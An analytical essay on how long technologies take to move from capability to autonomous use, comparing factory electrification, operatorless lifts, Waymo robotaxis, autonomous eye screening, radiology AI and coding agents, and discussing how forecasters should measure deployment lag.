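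The obstacles also differ from product to product. The dishwasher dates from 1889, reached substantial sales in 1912 and peaked in 1961. It needed special soap and better racks, and households had to change their ideas about cleanliness and who washed up. The electric knife, the vacuum cleaner and the trash compactor needed no companion products and reached substantial sales within a year. But room air conditioners, which also needed no companion products, took 22 years. Kohli and colleagues found no general law that explains these differences.

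### Electricity and the factory

Power stations had opened in New York and London by 1881. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a Faster, Please! commentary on the work of the economic historian Paul David. Their share had reached about half by 1920.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the delayed gains from factory electrification with the slow returns from computers. A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine. According to History News Network, owners stacked production on several floors around it, with drive belts all running at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then lay out the factory in the order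 of the work, often on a single floor. That usually meant a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon a steam-powered one that still worked.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply after the First World War, as companies adopted a new kind of factory based on electric power. These factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

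Half of factory power was electric 89 years after Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831. Development took 50 of those years, which gives a multiplier of 1.8. Counting from the first practical dynamos in 1867 gives 3.8. If engineers had developed the generator in half the time, the old factories would still have lasted just as long, so the delay in this case looks more like a fixed lag than a multiplier.

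The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related pattern, the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major technology first spend time and money on training, new procedures and reorganisation. Official statistics count the cost of this work but mostly don't count its results as output, so measured productivity falls or grows more slowly before it picks up.

Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who settle 100,000 claims a year. For two years, ten of them stop settling claims to reorganise files and write rules for an AI system, and the annual total drops to 90,000. In the third year all 100 settle claims again and, with the system's help, settle 120,000. Anyone judging by claims per clerk would see a 10% fall for the first two years and might conclude that the system was useless.

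The J-curve therefore delays a technology's visible effects, but not necessarily its use. A forecaster who estimates the date of use from productivity figures may put it years too late. A useless system would produce the same fall in productivity, however, so weak growth alone can't confirm that gains are on the way. As with the factories, the length of the delay depends on how much a firm has to reorganise, and the theory doesn't link that to how long the technology took to develop.

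### Lifts without operators

Lifts are a closer match for autonomous use, because the change removed a person who had been running the machine. Automatic lifts existed by 1900. The engineering history suggests that something other than fear delayed their adoption, although people sometimes say that passengers took fifty years to trust them.

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, begins with a push-button patent from 1886. The passenger had to hold the button down until the lift reached the right floor. A design from 1891 needed only one push and had a button for each floor, but it could serve only one passenger or group at a time. That limit was acceptable in private houses and small apartment buildings, which were the first to use lifts without operators.

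An automatic lift in a busy building had to stop level with the floor from high speed, collect several passengers on one trip and share calls with the lifts beside it. Engineers solved the levelling problem in the early 1920s, and in 1925 a team at the manufacturer Otis filed patents for a system that could handle the calls. One version kept an operator, and Elevator World reports that another, filed three months later, needed none.

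Owners still didn't usually put operatorless lifts in busy buildings, even though four operators, enough to run two lifts around the clock, cost about $4,000 a year. But passengers had to open and close the doors themselves. Powered doors were available, but Gray suggests manufacturers may have thought them unsafe without an operator present. Some buildings compromised with a switch that let operators run the lifts at rush hour and passengers run them the rest of the time.

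Otis began installing lifts "without attendant" in large new office buildings around 1950. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) identifies the Atlantic Refining Company's building in Dallas as the first. According to Time's *Goods & Services*, Otis claimed that a later electronic system made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time. The system could send more cars up in the morning and down in the evening, and cost 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators.

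Some resistance to lifts without operators remained. In a 1953 newspaper clipping in the Pessimists Archive, the president of a union representing 4,000 operators and starters told tenants that operators prevented robberies and assaults. According to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, Westinghouse introduced a lift with a recorded voice in 1954 to help passengers get used to travelling without an operator.

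Otis filed its patents for automatic lifts twenty years before 15,000 attendants went on strike in New York in 1945. *The Strike That Automated Passenger Lifts* credits the strike with automating lifts and says manufacturers started work on automatic ones after it. The strike may still have made owners keener to buy them.

The multiplier for lifts depends almost entirely on the capability date. If that date is 1886, large office buildings first ran lifts without operators 64 years later.

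| Event taken as the capability date | Technical timeline | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1891: one-push control for a single passenger or group | 5 years | 12.8 |
| 1925: patents for an operatorless system that handles many calls | 39 years | 1.6 |
| 1950: lifts that can manage a busy office without an operator | 64 years | 1 |

The most defensible date for when automatic elevators were ready for busy offices is 1950, so most of the famous delay in adopting them came from unfinished engineering. The years between 1925 and 1950 are harder to classify, because passengers had to close the doors themselves, which was partly a technical problem and partly a question of what building owners would accept.

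### Bad first versions

Many inventions had the same gap between a working device and a useful one. Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, written for the research group AI Impacts, that the first version of a technology almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message of a few dozen words, and failed after three weeks. The first plane to fly across the Atlantic crash-landed in Ireland.

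Technologies often improve quickly after a crude first version. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. The first laser was too weak to produce a spot that its makers could photograph for publication, yet doctors were using lasers in eye surgery within 18 months. Penicillin took much longer because doubts and misunderstandings about its properties delayed its development by ten years. The main exception is the atomic bomb, because scarce materials and wartime urgency forced its designers to make it usable from the start.

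Korzekwa gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the post's four patterns is mostly wrong, and warned that the sample favoured inventions with clear measures of progress. If the pattern holds, though, a lag counted from invention includes years when engineers were still making the technology good enough to use. Those years belong in the technical timeline, so Comin and Hobijn's 47 years would be far too long an estimate of deployment lag.

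### How much of this applies to AI

AI software reaches customers through computers and networks they already have, so the long waits for ships, power lines and factories are poor guides to how soon it will arrive. Recent digital technologies are a better comparison. Their lags were shorter, at two to eight years, partly because they also used equipment that was already in place.

The need to reorganise work carries over to AI much better. An insurer that adds AI to a process designed for clerks is in much the same position as a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts. But office procedures don't wear out as buildings do, so a manager may never be forced to replace them, though a determined one could do so within a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread like a normal technology, which requires this kind of friction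 to last even when the software arrives quickly.

The historical record provides the least evidence about autonomy. Comin and Hobijn measure lags only until a country starts using a technology, and people still drove the cars and flew the planes. Lifts are the only case here in which institutions removed an operator, and they did so first where the job was easiest.

The most reasonable reading of this evidence is a fixed lag chosen for the kind of technology and the amount of reorganisation it requires, perhaps slightly shorter if the technology arrives later. The evidence doesn't support a lag proportional to development time. The household products come closest, but their incubation time isn't development time, and much of the time they took to reach peak sales was fixed. A single fixed lag for all technologies doesn't fit either, since the averages range from two years to more than a century.

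All these estimates also come from technologies that succeeded. Kohli and colleagues left out failures because data on them are hard to find, and the cross-country studies cover technologies that became important. Companies may be especially likely to abandon products that are slow both to develop and to sell, so the link between slow development and slow sales could be stronger than these estimates suggest.

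They also make the lags look too short for forecasting. Suppose autonomous use in insurance has a 30% chance of never happening, and that if it does happen, the median lag is six years, with the same spread as in the earlier lognormal example. The chance that autonomous use has begun then reaches 50% eight years after the capability date.

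## Driverless cars and medical AI

Regulators and insurers have helped and hindered driverless cars and medical software much more than they did the switch to lifts without operators. In both fields, companies have asked to remove the person whose job is to catch mistakes, and in a few places they have succeeded. These cases show roughly how long each stage took and what caused the delay.

### From the desert to a taxi service

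In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars in the Mojave Desert. The best car covered a little over seven of the course's 142 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base in California, which had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Six of eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles, obeying traffic rules among cars with human drivers.

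Google hired engineers from those teams and started its own project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, took the first solo ride in a driverless car on public roads, traveling through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

Waymo began carrying members of the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in April 2017, with an employee at the wheel ready to take over. It started charging for a taxi service in December 2018, still mostly with employees in the cars. The driverless service opened to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. By 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and planning services in London and Tokyo, according to Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

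### Calculating the multiplier

Sixteen years passed between the first race and the public service. The multiplier depends on when the capability arrived, and reasonable people can disagree about that date by more than a decade.

| Capability date | What existed then | Multiplier for the first public service (2020) | Multiplier for service in 15 cities (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Cars that could finish a course on closed streets | 16/3 = 5.3 | 22/3 = 7.3 |
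| 2015 | A car that carried one passenger alone on public roads | 16/11 = 1.5 | 22/11 = 2 |
| 2020 | Cars that could carry anyone around part of a city | 16/16 = 1 | 22/16 = 1.4 |

The figure of 5.3 depends on counting in whole years, even if everyone agrees on 2007. The first race was early in 2004 and the last was late in 2007, so counting in months lowers the multiplier to 4.5. The 2015 figure only falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

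Suppose a forecaster uses driving to predict when an insurer will let software settle claims alone, and the capability is four years away. Counting from December 2026, a multiplier of 5.3 puts autonomous use in 2048, and a multiplier of 1.5 puts it at the end of 2032. Treating the same history as a fixed lag of thirteen or five years after the capability arrives gives 2043 or 2035, a range that is still wide but about half the size.

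Collecting more cases wouldn't solve this by itself. If one history can yield 1.5 or 5.3 depending on who picks the capability date, an average over many histories will mostly reflect how people pick the dates. The forecaster has to choose the job and the standard before looking at the dates, and the starting point needs the same discipline.

A driverless car's job is to carry passengers around a city. It is hard to defend 2007 as the date when cars could do this, because the cars of that year had never driven among pedestrians. The 2015 date is better, but it rests on one trip by a slow prototype. If the standard is "no more injuries than human drivers, over a whole service area", the earliest plausible date is 2019 or 2020, and the multiplier for the first public service falls close to 1. By that standard, most of what looks like a long deployment lag was part of the technical timeline,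 as it was with lifts.

Another kind of multiplier compares how long deployment took with how long people forecast it would take. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Five years later, in 2017, Waymo began carrying members of the public, but with an employee at the wheel. Service without an employee took eight years, 1.6 times as long as the forecast. That ratio corrects for optimism if Brin meant rides without an employee, and for the step from supervised to autonomous use if he meant rides with one.

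### Engineering or permission

The law delayed Waymo very little in Phoenix. In 2015 Arizona's governor told state agencies to support self-driving tests, and a 2018 order set terms for cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo had to confirm that its cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if something failed, but it didn't need a regulator to approve the technology. No Texas law prevented Mahan's ride. So Waymo spent 2015 to 2020 mainly on making its cars handle more situations and gathering evidence that they did.

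When the service opened, Waymo's cars had driven only about 65,000 miles in the Phoenix area with nobody at the wheel, compared with some six million in 2019 alone with an employee ready to take over. By the 3/n rule, 65,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only injury-crash rates above 46 per million miles. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles where Waymo operates, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so the driverless record alone could not have ruled out a rate twelve times as high. The decision to remove the employees must have rested on the supervised miles, simulation and engineering judgement.

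Waymo could use supervised miles as evidence for unsupervised driving because employees' interventions are easy to log and engineers can replay them in simulation to see what the car would have done. Other institutions would also have to rely on supervised work, since a hospital or insurer that required proof from unsupervised work before allowing any would never start. But few offices can log and replay a wrongly settled claim in this way, which matters for estimating how long they will take.

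California was slower. Its motor vehicle department decides which cars may drive on the road, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The department let Waymo test cars without anyone inside in October 2018. In August 2023, after postponing the vote twice, the commission allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That was almost three years after the public service began in Phoenix. San Francisco is also a harder place to drive, so three years is best treated as an upper limit on the delay that permits added.

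The same vote covered Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Cruise had passed every legal stage but had to start over within three months of the vote, much as in the example where any failure sends a project back to the pilot. Estimating the lag from Waymo alone would miss setbacks like this one.

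Officials also refuse permission for reasons unrelated to crashes. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some of the largest American cities are still reluctant to admit Waymo because of concerns about disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs. Better engineering might help with the traffic, but it would increase the concern about jobs.

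### The crash record

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. El Español reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

Auto.cz notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, covers places where it hardly ever snows and can't adjust for the time of day. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human injury figures, because drivers don't report every minor crash. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate. Some critics object that new cars with expensive sensors will always look good beside an average fleet that includes old cars, and that the gap comes mostly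 from automatic emergency braking.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently studied a smaller sample of about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

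The results differed a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though on a small sample. It would have been reasonable for a San Francisco regulator to ask for local evidence after seeing the Phoenix record.

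The published crash figures are mostly consistent once their different definitions of a crash are taken into account. California counts any contact, however slight, and on that basis Waymo had 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes from automated vehicles generally and judged that only 22% would have led a person to call the police. Applying that share to California's figure gives about 1.3 per million miles, very close to the IIHS rate.

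A lower death rate is the hardest safety improvement to prove. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a company would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Waymo's total passed that distance only in the spring of 2026, more than five years after its public service began, and Clubic reports that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. If Arizona had required such proof before allowing cars without an employee inside, Waymo would have had to drive all those miles with employees in the cars.

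### Spread since 2020

For more than two years after the public opening, very little happened outside Phoenix. Waymo (2023) was still writing about its first million driverless miles in February 2023. Weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that a million was likely by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. In February 2026, according to Hong, the figure was a little over 400,000. Infobae reported more than 500,000 in September, with about 4,000 vehicles.

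| Period | Weekly rides | Doubling time | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to April 2025 | 10,000 to 250,000 | 5 months | 10,000 |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | 250,000 to 400,000 | 15 months | 15,000 |
| February to September 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 22 months | 14,000 |

Waymo's percentage growth has fallen sharply, while the number of rides it adds each month has stayed about the same since early 2025. Waymo is still far from the ceiling that such a slowdown would indicate on a logistic curve. It drives about 200 million miles a year without a driver, or one in 15,000 of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive. Its growth is limited by the supply of cars, money and permits, and by occasional safety problems. A forecaster who had fitted a logistic curve to the first two years would have been wrong by more than half within ten months.

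Waymo's figures in California show some of these constraints. Hubbard found that its rides there fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the miles its cars drove rose by 18%. The company had stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. September was a record month, with about 357,000 rides a week. The cars drove 47.9% of the quarter's miles without a passenger, perhaps because the fleet was growing faster than demand or because cars were preparing new territory.

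The service also still appears to lose money, though Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results together with those of several other businesses. Hong gives that group's third-quarter revenue as $372 million and its operating loss as $2.05 billion. Waymo has raised $16 billion from investors this year and borrowed another $5 billion. A company without such patient backers would have stopped at the cost stage, regardless of its crash record.

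Waymo's cars are autonomous under the definition used so far, since nobody approves individual manoeuvres, but people still help them. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in one quarter at which a remote team helped a car, about four for every 100 rides or one every 200 miles. The rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so the number of helpers presumably grows with the mileage.

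Waymo now opens new cities faster than it opened Phoenix, where it took three and a half years to go from the first selected passengers to a driverless service for everyone. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, it started a limited service during 2026 and let anyone use it from 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In San Diego, Waymo had to wait until mid-August for state permission, then opened to everyone within two months. But it still repeats part of the process in each city, since it first maps the streets with employees driving. El Español reports plans for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

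### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations, but many don't. The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff founded a company in 2010 to offer the test at ordinary clinics. Its software, IDx-DR, analyses photographs of the retina and recommends either seeing a specialist or repeating the test in a year, without a doctor looking at the photographs first.

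The software's pivotal trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary-care sites in 2017. The software detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of those without it. The company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2018 and received authorisation in April. The software was the first medical device the agency had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

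Legal review of the diagnostic software took only three months, although medical regulators have a reputation for being slow. The decision was easier because the approval covered only one disease, one type of camera, and adults who had not already been diagnosed with the disease. A specialist would examine everyone with a positive result, so the software acted alone only when it sent someone home. The company also accepted legal responsibility for the software's diagnoses. Waymo is in a similar position because it runs the taxi service that uses its driving system. In both cases, one company was willing to take responsibility for mistakes, so nobody had to negotiate over who would.

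Getting paid took much longer. American doctors bill insurers with standard codes, and this kind of test had no code until January 2021. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, had no national price for it until January 2022. That was 45 months after the authorisation, 15 times as long as the review had taken. In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, Pfeffer, Hoff and Shah (2024) say this sort of problem arises because decisions to approve medical AI are separate from decisions to pay for it. They add that hospitals have small technology budgets, so vendors invent business models to subsidise adoption.

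Medicare's payment for a test isn't necessarily enough to cover a clinic's costs. It was around $45, so a clinic that spent $15,000 on a camera would need more than 330 paid tests to recover that amount, not counting the software or the time of the person who takes the pictures. A small practice might take several years to see that many people with diabetes.

AI eye screening has been used very little compared with the need. Researchers found about 15,000 claims for it in a large database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023. Nearly 30 million Americans have a diabetes diagnosis, so that is about one claim for every 2,000 of them over five years. The database doesn't cover everybody and some clinics don't bill for the test separately, but even ten times as many claims would cover only a small share of these patients.

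Doctors took up supervised or low-risk AI much faster over part of the same period. An American Medical Association survey cited by PBS found that 66% of doctors had used AI tools in 2024, up from 38% the year before, mostly for administrative and other low-risk tasks. The comparison is rough, because a doctor can try a writing tool in an afternoon without asking an insurer, while the eye test requires a camera, a room and billing.

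The multiplier for eye screening is small if autonomous use means the first legal sale. Counting from the company's founding in 2010, the 2017 trial showed the capability after seven years and authorisation came after eight, which gives a multiplier of 1.1. If use requires a national Medicare price, which took 12 years, the multiplier is 1.7. If it means that a large share of patients get the test this way, the multiplier can't be calculated, because that had not happened by mid-2023. Abràmoff had been working on automated analysis of retinal images for about a decade before he founded the company, and counting from 2000 would lower the first two multipliers to 1.06 and 1.3.

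### Radiology after the 2016 forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected software to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and ten years have now passed.

By the middle of 2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Almost all of the radiology devices assist a radiologist, who still signs the report. They move urgent scans to the top of the queue, mark suspicious spots or measure organs.

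The number of radiologists did not fall. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, about 1,200, and employers were struggling to fill vacancies. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

If the count starts in 2016 and Hinton's five years is the technical timeline, the multiplier is at least 2 and still rising. Unfinished cases like this give only a lower limit, and leaving them out biases any average downwards. Five years is also an optimistic capability date, because a tool that finds lung nodules does only one part of a radiologist's job. The question of how much of the delay is due to missing ability comes up again with office work.

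AI has rarely been permitted to read medical images on its own, and, as with the eye test, only in easy cases. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European safety certificate for ChestLink, which writes the final report on a chest X-ray by itself if it finds nothing abnormal and leaves all others to a radiologist. When Danish researchers ran ChestLink on X-rays from about 1,500 hospital patients, it could have reported roughly 8% of them without a doctor. Many patients in a general hospital are ill, so few X-rays are clearly normal, and the share would be higher in a screening programme for healthy people.

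At 8%, a department that adopts the software still needs nearly all its radiologists, and has to buy, check and insure the system for a small saving. Adoption therefore fails at the cost stage, but the saving is small because the legal permission is so narrow. Widening the permission would increase the saving, and for that a regulator would want evidence about abnormal scans, where a missed cancer can kill.

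Supervising AI may also change how radiologists work. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. They also describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. If radiologists behave the same way, their record of agreeing with the software is weak evidence for letting it work without them.

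### How long a sector takes

Bengio and colleagues give three to five years as the lag in healthcare between human-level results in research and wide use. AI eye screening had its trial result in 2017, a billing code three and a half years later and a national price after four and a half. The range fits the time it took to get permission and payment, but eye screening was still not in wide use by mid-2023, six years after the trial. Bengio and colleagues attribute their range to a 2022 article on why healthcare lags, by the economists Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis, so it is older than most current AI systems and reflects how hospitals dealt with narrower ones.

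*Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) found that 27% of American hospitals used AI for operations, such as scheduling, and 14% employed people with AI skills. Larger hospitals and those in metropolitan areas were ahead, as they had been with the internet and electronic medical records. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals hadn't adopted AI for operations even though these uses don't need FDA clearance, so regulation can't be the whole explanation for slow adoption.

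Adoption varies as much across other sectors. Bengio and colleagues report that use of general-purpose AI in the United States ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and in agriculture. For driving, they cite a panel of experts who expect deployment still to be limited in 2030 because of public resistance, infrastructure needs and opposition from regulators. Measured by miles driven, it almost certainly will be. Even if Waymo doubled its mileage every year, faster than its rides are growing now, it would drive about 3.2 billion miles in 2030, or 0.1% of American driving. Those miles would be concentrated in the cities Waymo serves, so people living there might not consider deployment limited.

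According to the same review, experts disagree about what comes next. Some expect rapid uptake to spread as firms see rivals gain from AI, while others think organisations and regulators will need years however good the technology gets. Driverless services opened several times faster in later cities than in Phoenix, which supports the first view, but a slow, steady supply of cars and permits has limited national growth, which supports the second.

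Neither field provides evidence that the legal or financial stages lengthen in proportion to development time. Eye screening took seven years to develop, and driverless taxis took between 11 and 16. The eye test took 45 months to go from authorisation to a national price, while riders could pay Waymo from the start. The length of each wait depended on the state, the insurer and how narrow the request was.

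The table lists the time each stage took. Some periods overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total lag. The medical figures are for eye screening unless labeled as radiology.

| Stage | Years in driving | Years in medicine | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early development to a system that can do the job | 11 (2004 to 2015) or 16 (2004 to 2020) | 7 (2010 to 2017) | Technical |
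| Supervised use or trial | 3.5 in Phoenix (2017 to 2020) | About 0.5 for the trial; in radiology, about ten years and continuing | Technical in driving; a mixture in radiology |
| Legal permission | Close to 0 in Arizona; up to 3 more in California | 0.25 (January to April 2018) | Legal |
| Payment | No separate wait, because riders pay | 2.75 to a billing code, 3.75 to a national price | Financial |
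| Opening in a further place | Under 1 in three cities in 2026 | No figure; each clinic needs a camera, staff and a way to bill | Technical and legal in driving; financial in medicine |
| Wide use | Not reached 6 years after the public opening | Not reached 5 years after authorisation | Financial and legal in driving; financial in medicine |

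## Coding agents, office work and the missing-ability objection

Programmers can use coding agents, which write, run and correct software over many steps, without a regulator's approval or an insurer's billing code. If institutions cause most of the deployment lag, the lag should have been short in programming, and it was. Most other office work doesn't need a regulator's approval either, yet agents do little of it. This may be because of friction inside companies, such as data permissions and layers of review, or because agents still can't do the work. If they can't, the capability date hasn't arrived, and a forecaster who fits a multiplier to the delay is measuring missing ability rather than deployment lag.

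### How quickly programmers adopted agents

*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the time horizon for software tasks, at a 50% success rate, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and six hours in 2025. At that pace it passed one hour early in 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, dates the point when coding agents "got really good" to November 2025, about nine months later. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the one-hour ability took about 27 months to arrive and practical use took about 36, a multiplier of 1.3.

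Even that small multiplier depends on how long a task the model must be able to do. An hour is a short task for a programmer. In November 2025 the best model's horizon was nearly five hours, so if the standard is half a day's work, the ability and the use arrived together and the multiplier is 1. Willison's date also rests on people's experience with the agents, so it is almost by definition a date of use.

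One of Willison's examples is Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify. His recorded code contributions are sparse from June to November 2025 and become frequent from December to February. Chief executives rarely have time to write software, but an agent can keep working while they are in meetings. They also don't need anyone's permission to try an agent, so a deployment lag of a few weeks is probably about as short as lags get.

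Other programmers followed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. AI companies went further. By August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (cited in Patel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

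### What programmers let agents do alone

By default, the user must approve each action Claude Code takes. Turning on full automatic approval is a small version of the insurer's decision to stop checking each claim. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

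The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026. So the most experienced users had become this trusting within five months, while Waymo carried passengers in Phoenix with an employee at the wheel for three and a half years. Some of the increase may come from selection, because people who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session. Even the most experienced users kept some form of manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

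Users who stop approving each step may still be watching. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. This is autonomous use, but it is more like a Waymo car with a remote team on call than an insurance claim processed without anyone looking at it.

Anthropic thinks programmers could hand over more work to coding agents than they do, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out, which suggests that trust and better product design contributed as well as model ability. They were still far shorter than the nearly five hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5.

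Anthropic points out that the 42-minute turn and METR's five-hour horizon aren't directly comparable. The 42 minutes is how long the agent ran, while the five hours is how long a person would need for the task. If they measured the same thing, the sevenfold gap would be almost three doublings, or eleven months at four months each. But if the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in 42 minutes and there is no overhang.

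Better evidence of an overhang would be users holding back when the agent would have succeeded. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People gave the agent more freedom as it improved, which looks like use following ability with a short delay. It doesn't show that much ability was going unused.

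Programmers still make most of the decisions about what to build. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry them out. A typical instruction led to about ten actions, with twelve for experts and five for novices, so an agent's autonomy depends partly on how well its user understands the problem. The study left out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which are probably the most autonomous.

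### Use in other offices

Outside software, many more people use AI than let it work on its own. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers built on its models. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

| What someone counted | Figure | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who reported a positive return on AI, in a Wharton survey of 801 | Three-quarters | Any use |
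| Work tasks that people did with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Mostly supervised |
| Agents' actions with no sign of a person involved | 27% | Possibly autonomous, and about half of all actions were in software |
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | Autonomous |

The 27% probably overstates autonomy, since a customer's staff may review the results later without Anthropic seeing it. It is also a share of actions, not of firms, and one coding agent can produce thousands of actions in a day. The figure could therefore be about the same even if only a tiny share of Anthropic's customers let agents handle claims or invoices unchecked.

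A 2026 article in Mint describes large companies where AI is "everywhere and nowhere at once". Employees use it to summarise meetings and draft emails, but their jobs have barely changed. Useful automation needs the right data, permissions and safeguards, and most firms have to build these from scratch because their systems differ. Executives also plan in five-year cycles and are still paying for systems they bought three years ago. Workers who think they are training their replacements have little reason to help.

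In the article's example, a typical insurer handling a claim for a minor car accident uses AI to speed up the paperwork but keeps every layer of review. It could instead let AI assess the damage from the customer's photographs, approve the claim and pay it almost at once. James Landay of Stanford expects companies to take five to ten years to reorganise this way, not two or three. Ethan Mollick of Wharton is more optimistic. He thinks the view that firms are stuck in pilots is outdated, because he keeps meeting companies that get real value from AI. They may both be right, since a firm can profit from faster paperwork for years without removing any approvals.

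### What coding has that other office work lacks

Programmers can often check an agent's work automatically. Many projects come with tests, short programs that check whether the software behaves as it should, so an agent can find its own mistakes and try again before anyone looks. Anthropic could look for passing tests and saved code when it judged whether sessions had succeeded, though only about a third of the sessions that produced code ended with evidence that strong. A claims manager usually has no such test, and may learn that a payment was wrong only when a customer complains or an auditor checks.

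Mistakes in code are also easy to undo, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as emailing a customer, to be irreversible. That figure reflects the tasks people have chosen to give agents, and mistakes in other work can be harder to undo. For example, an insurer that pays the wrong person may never get the money back.

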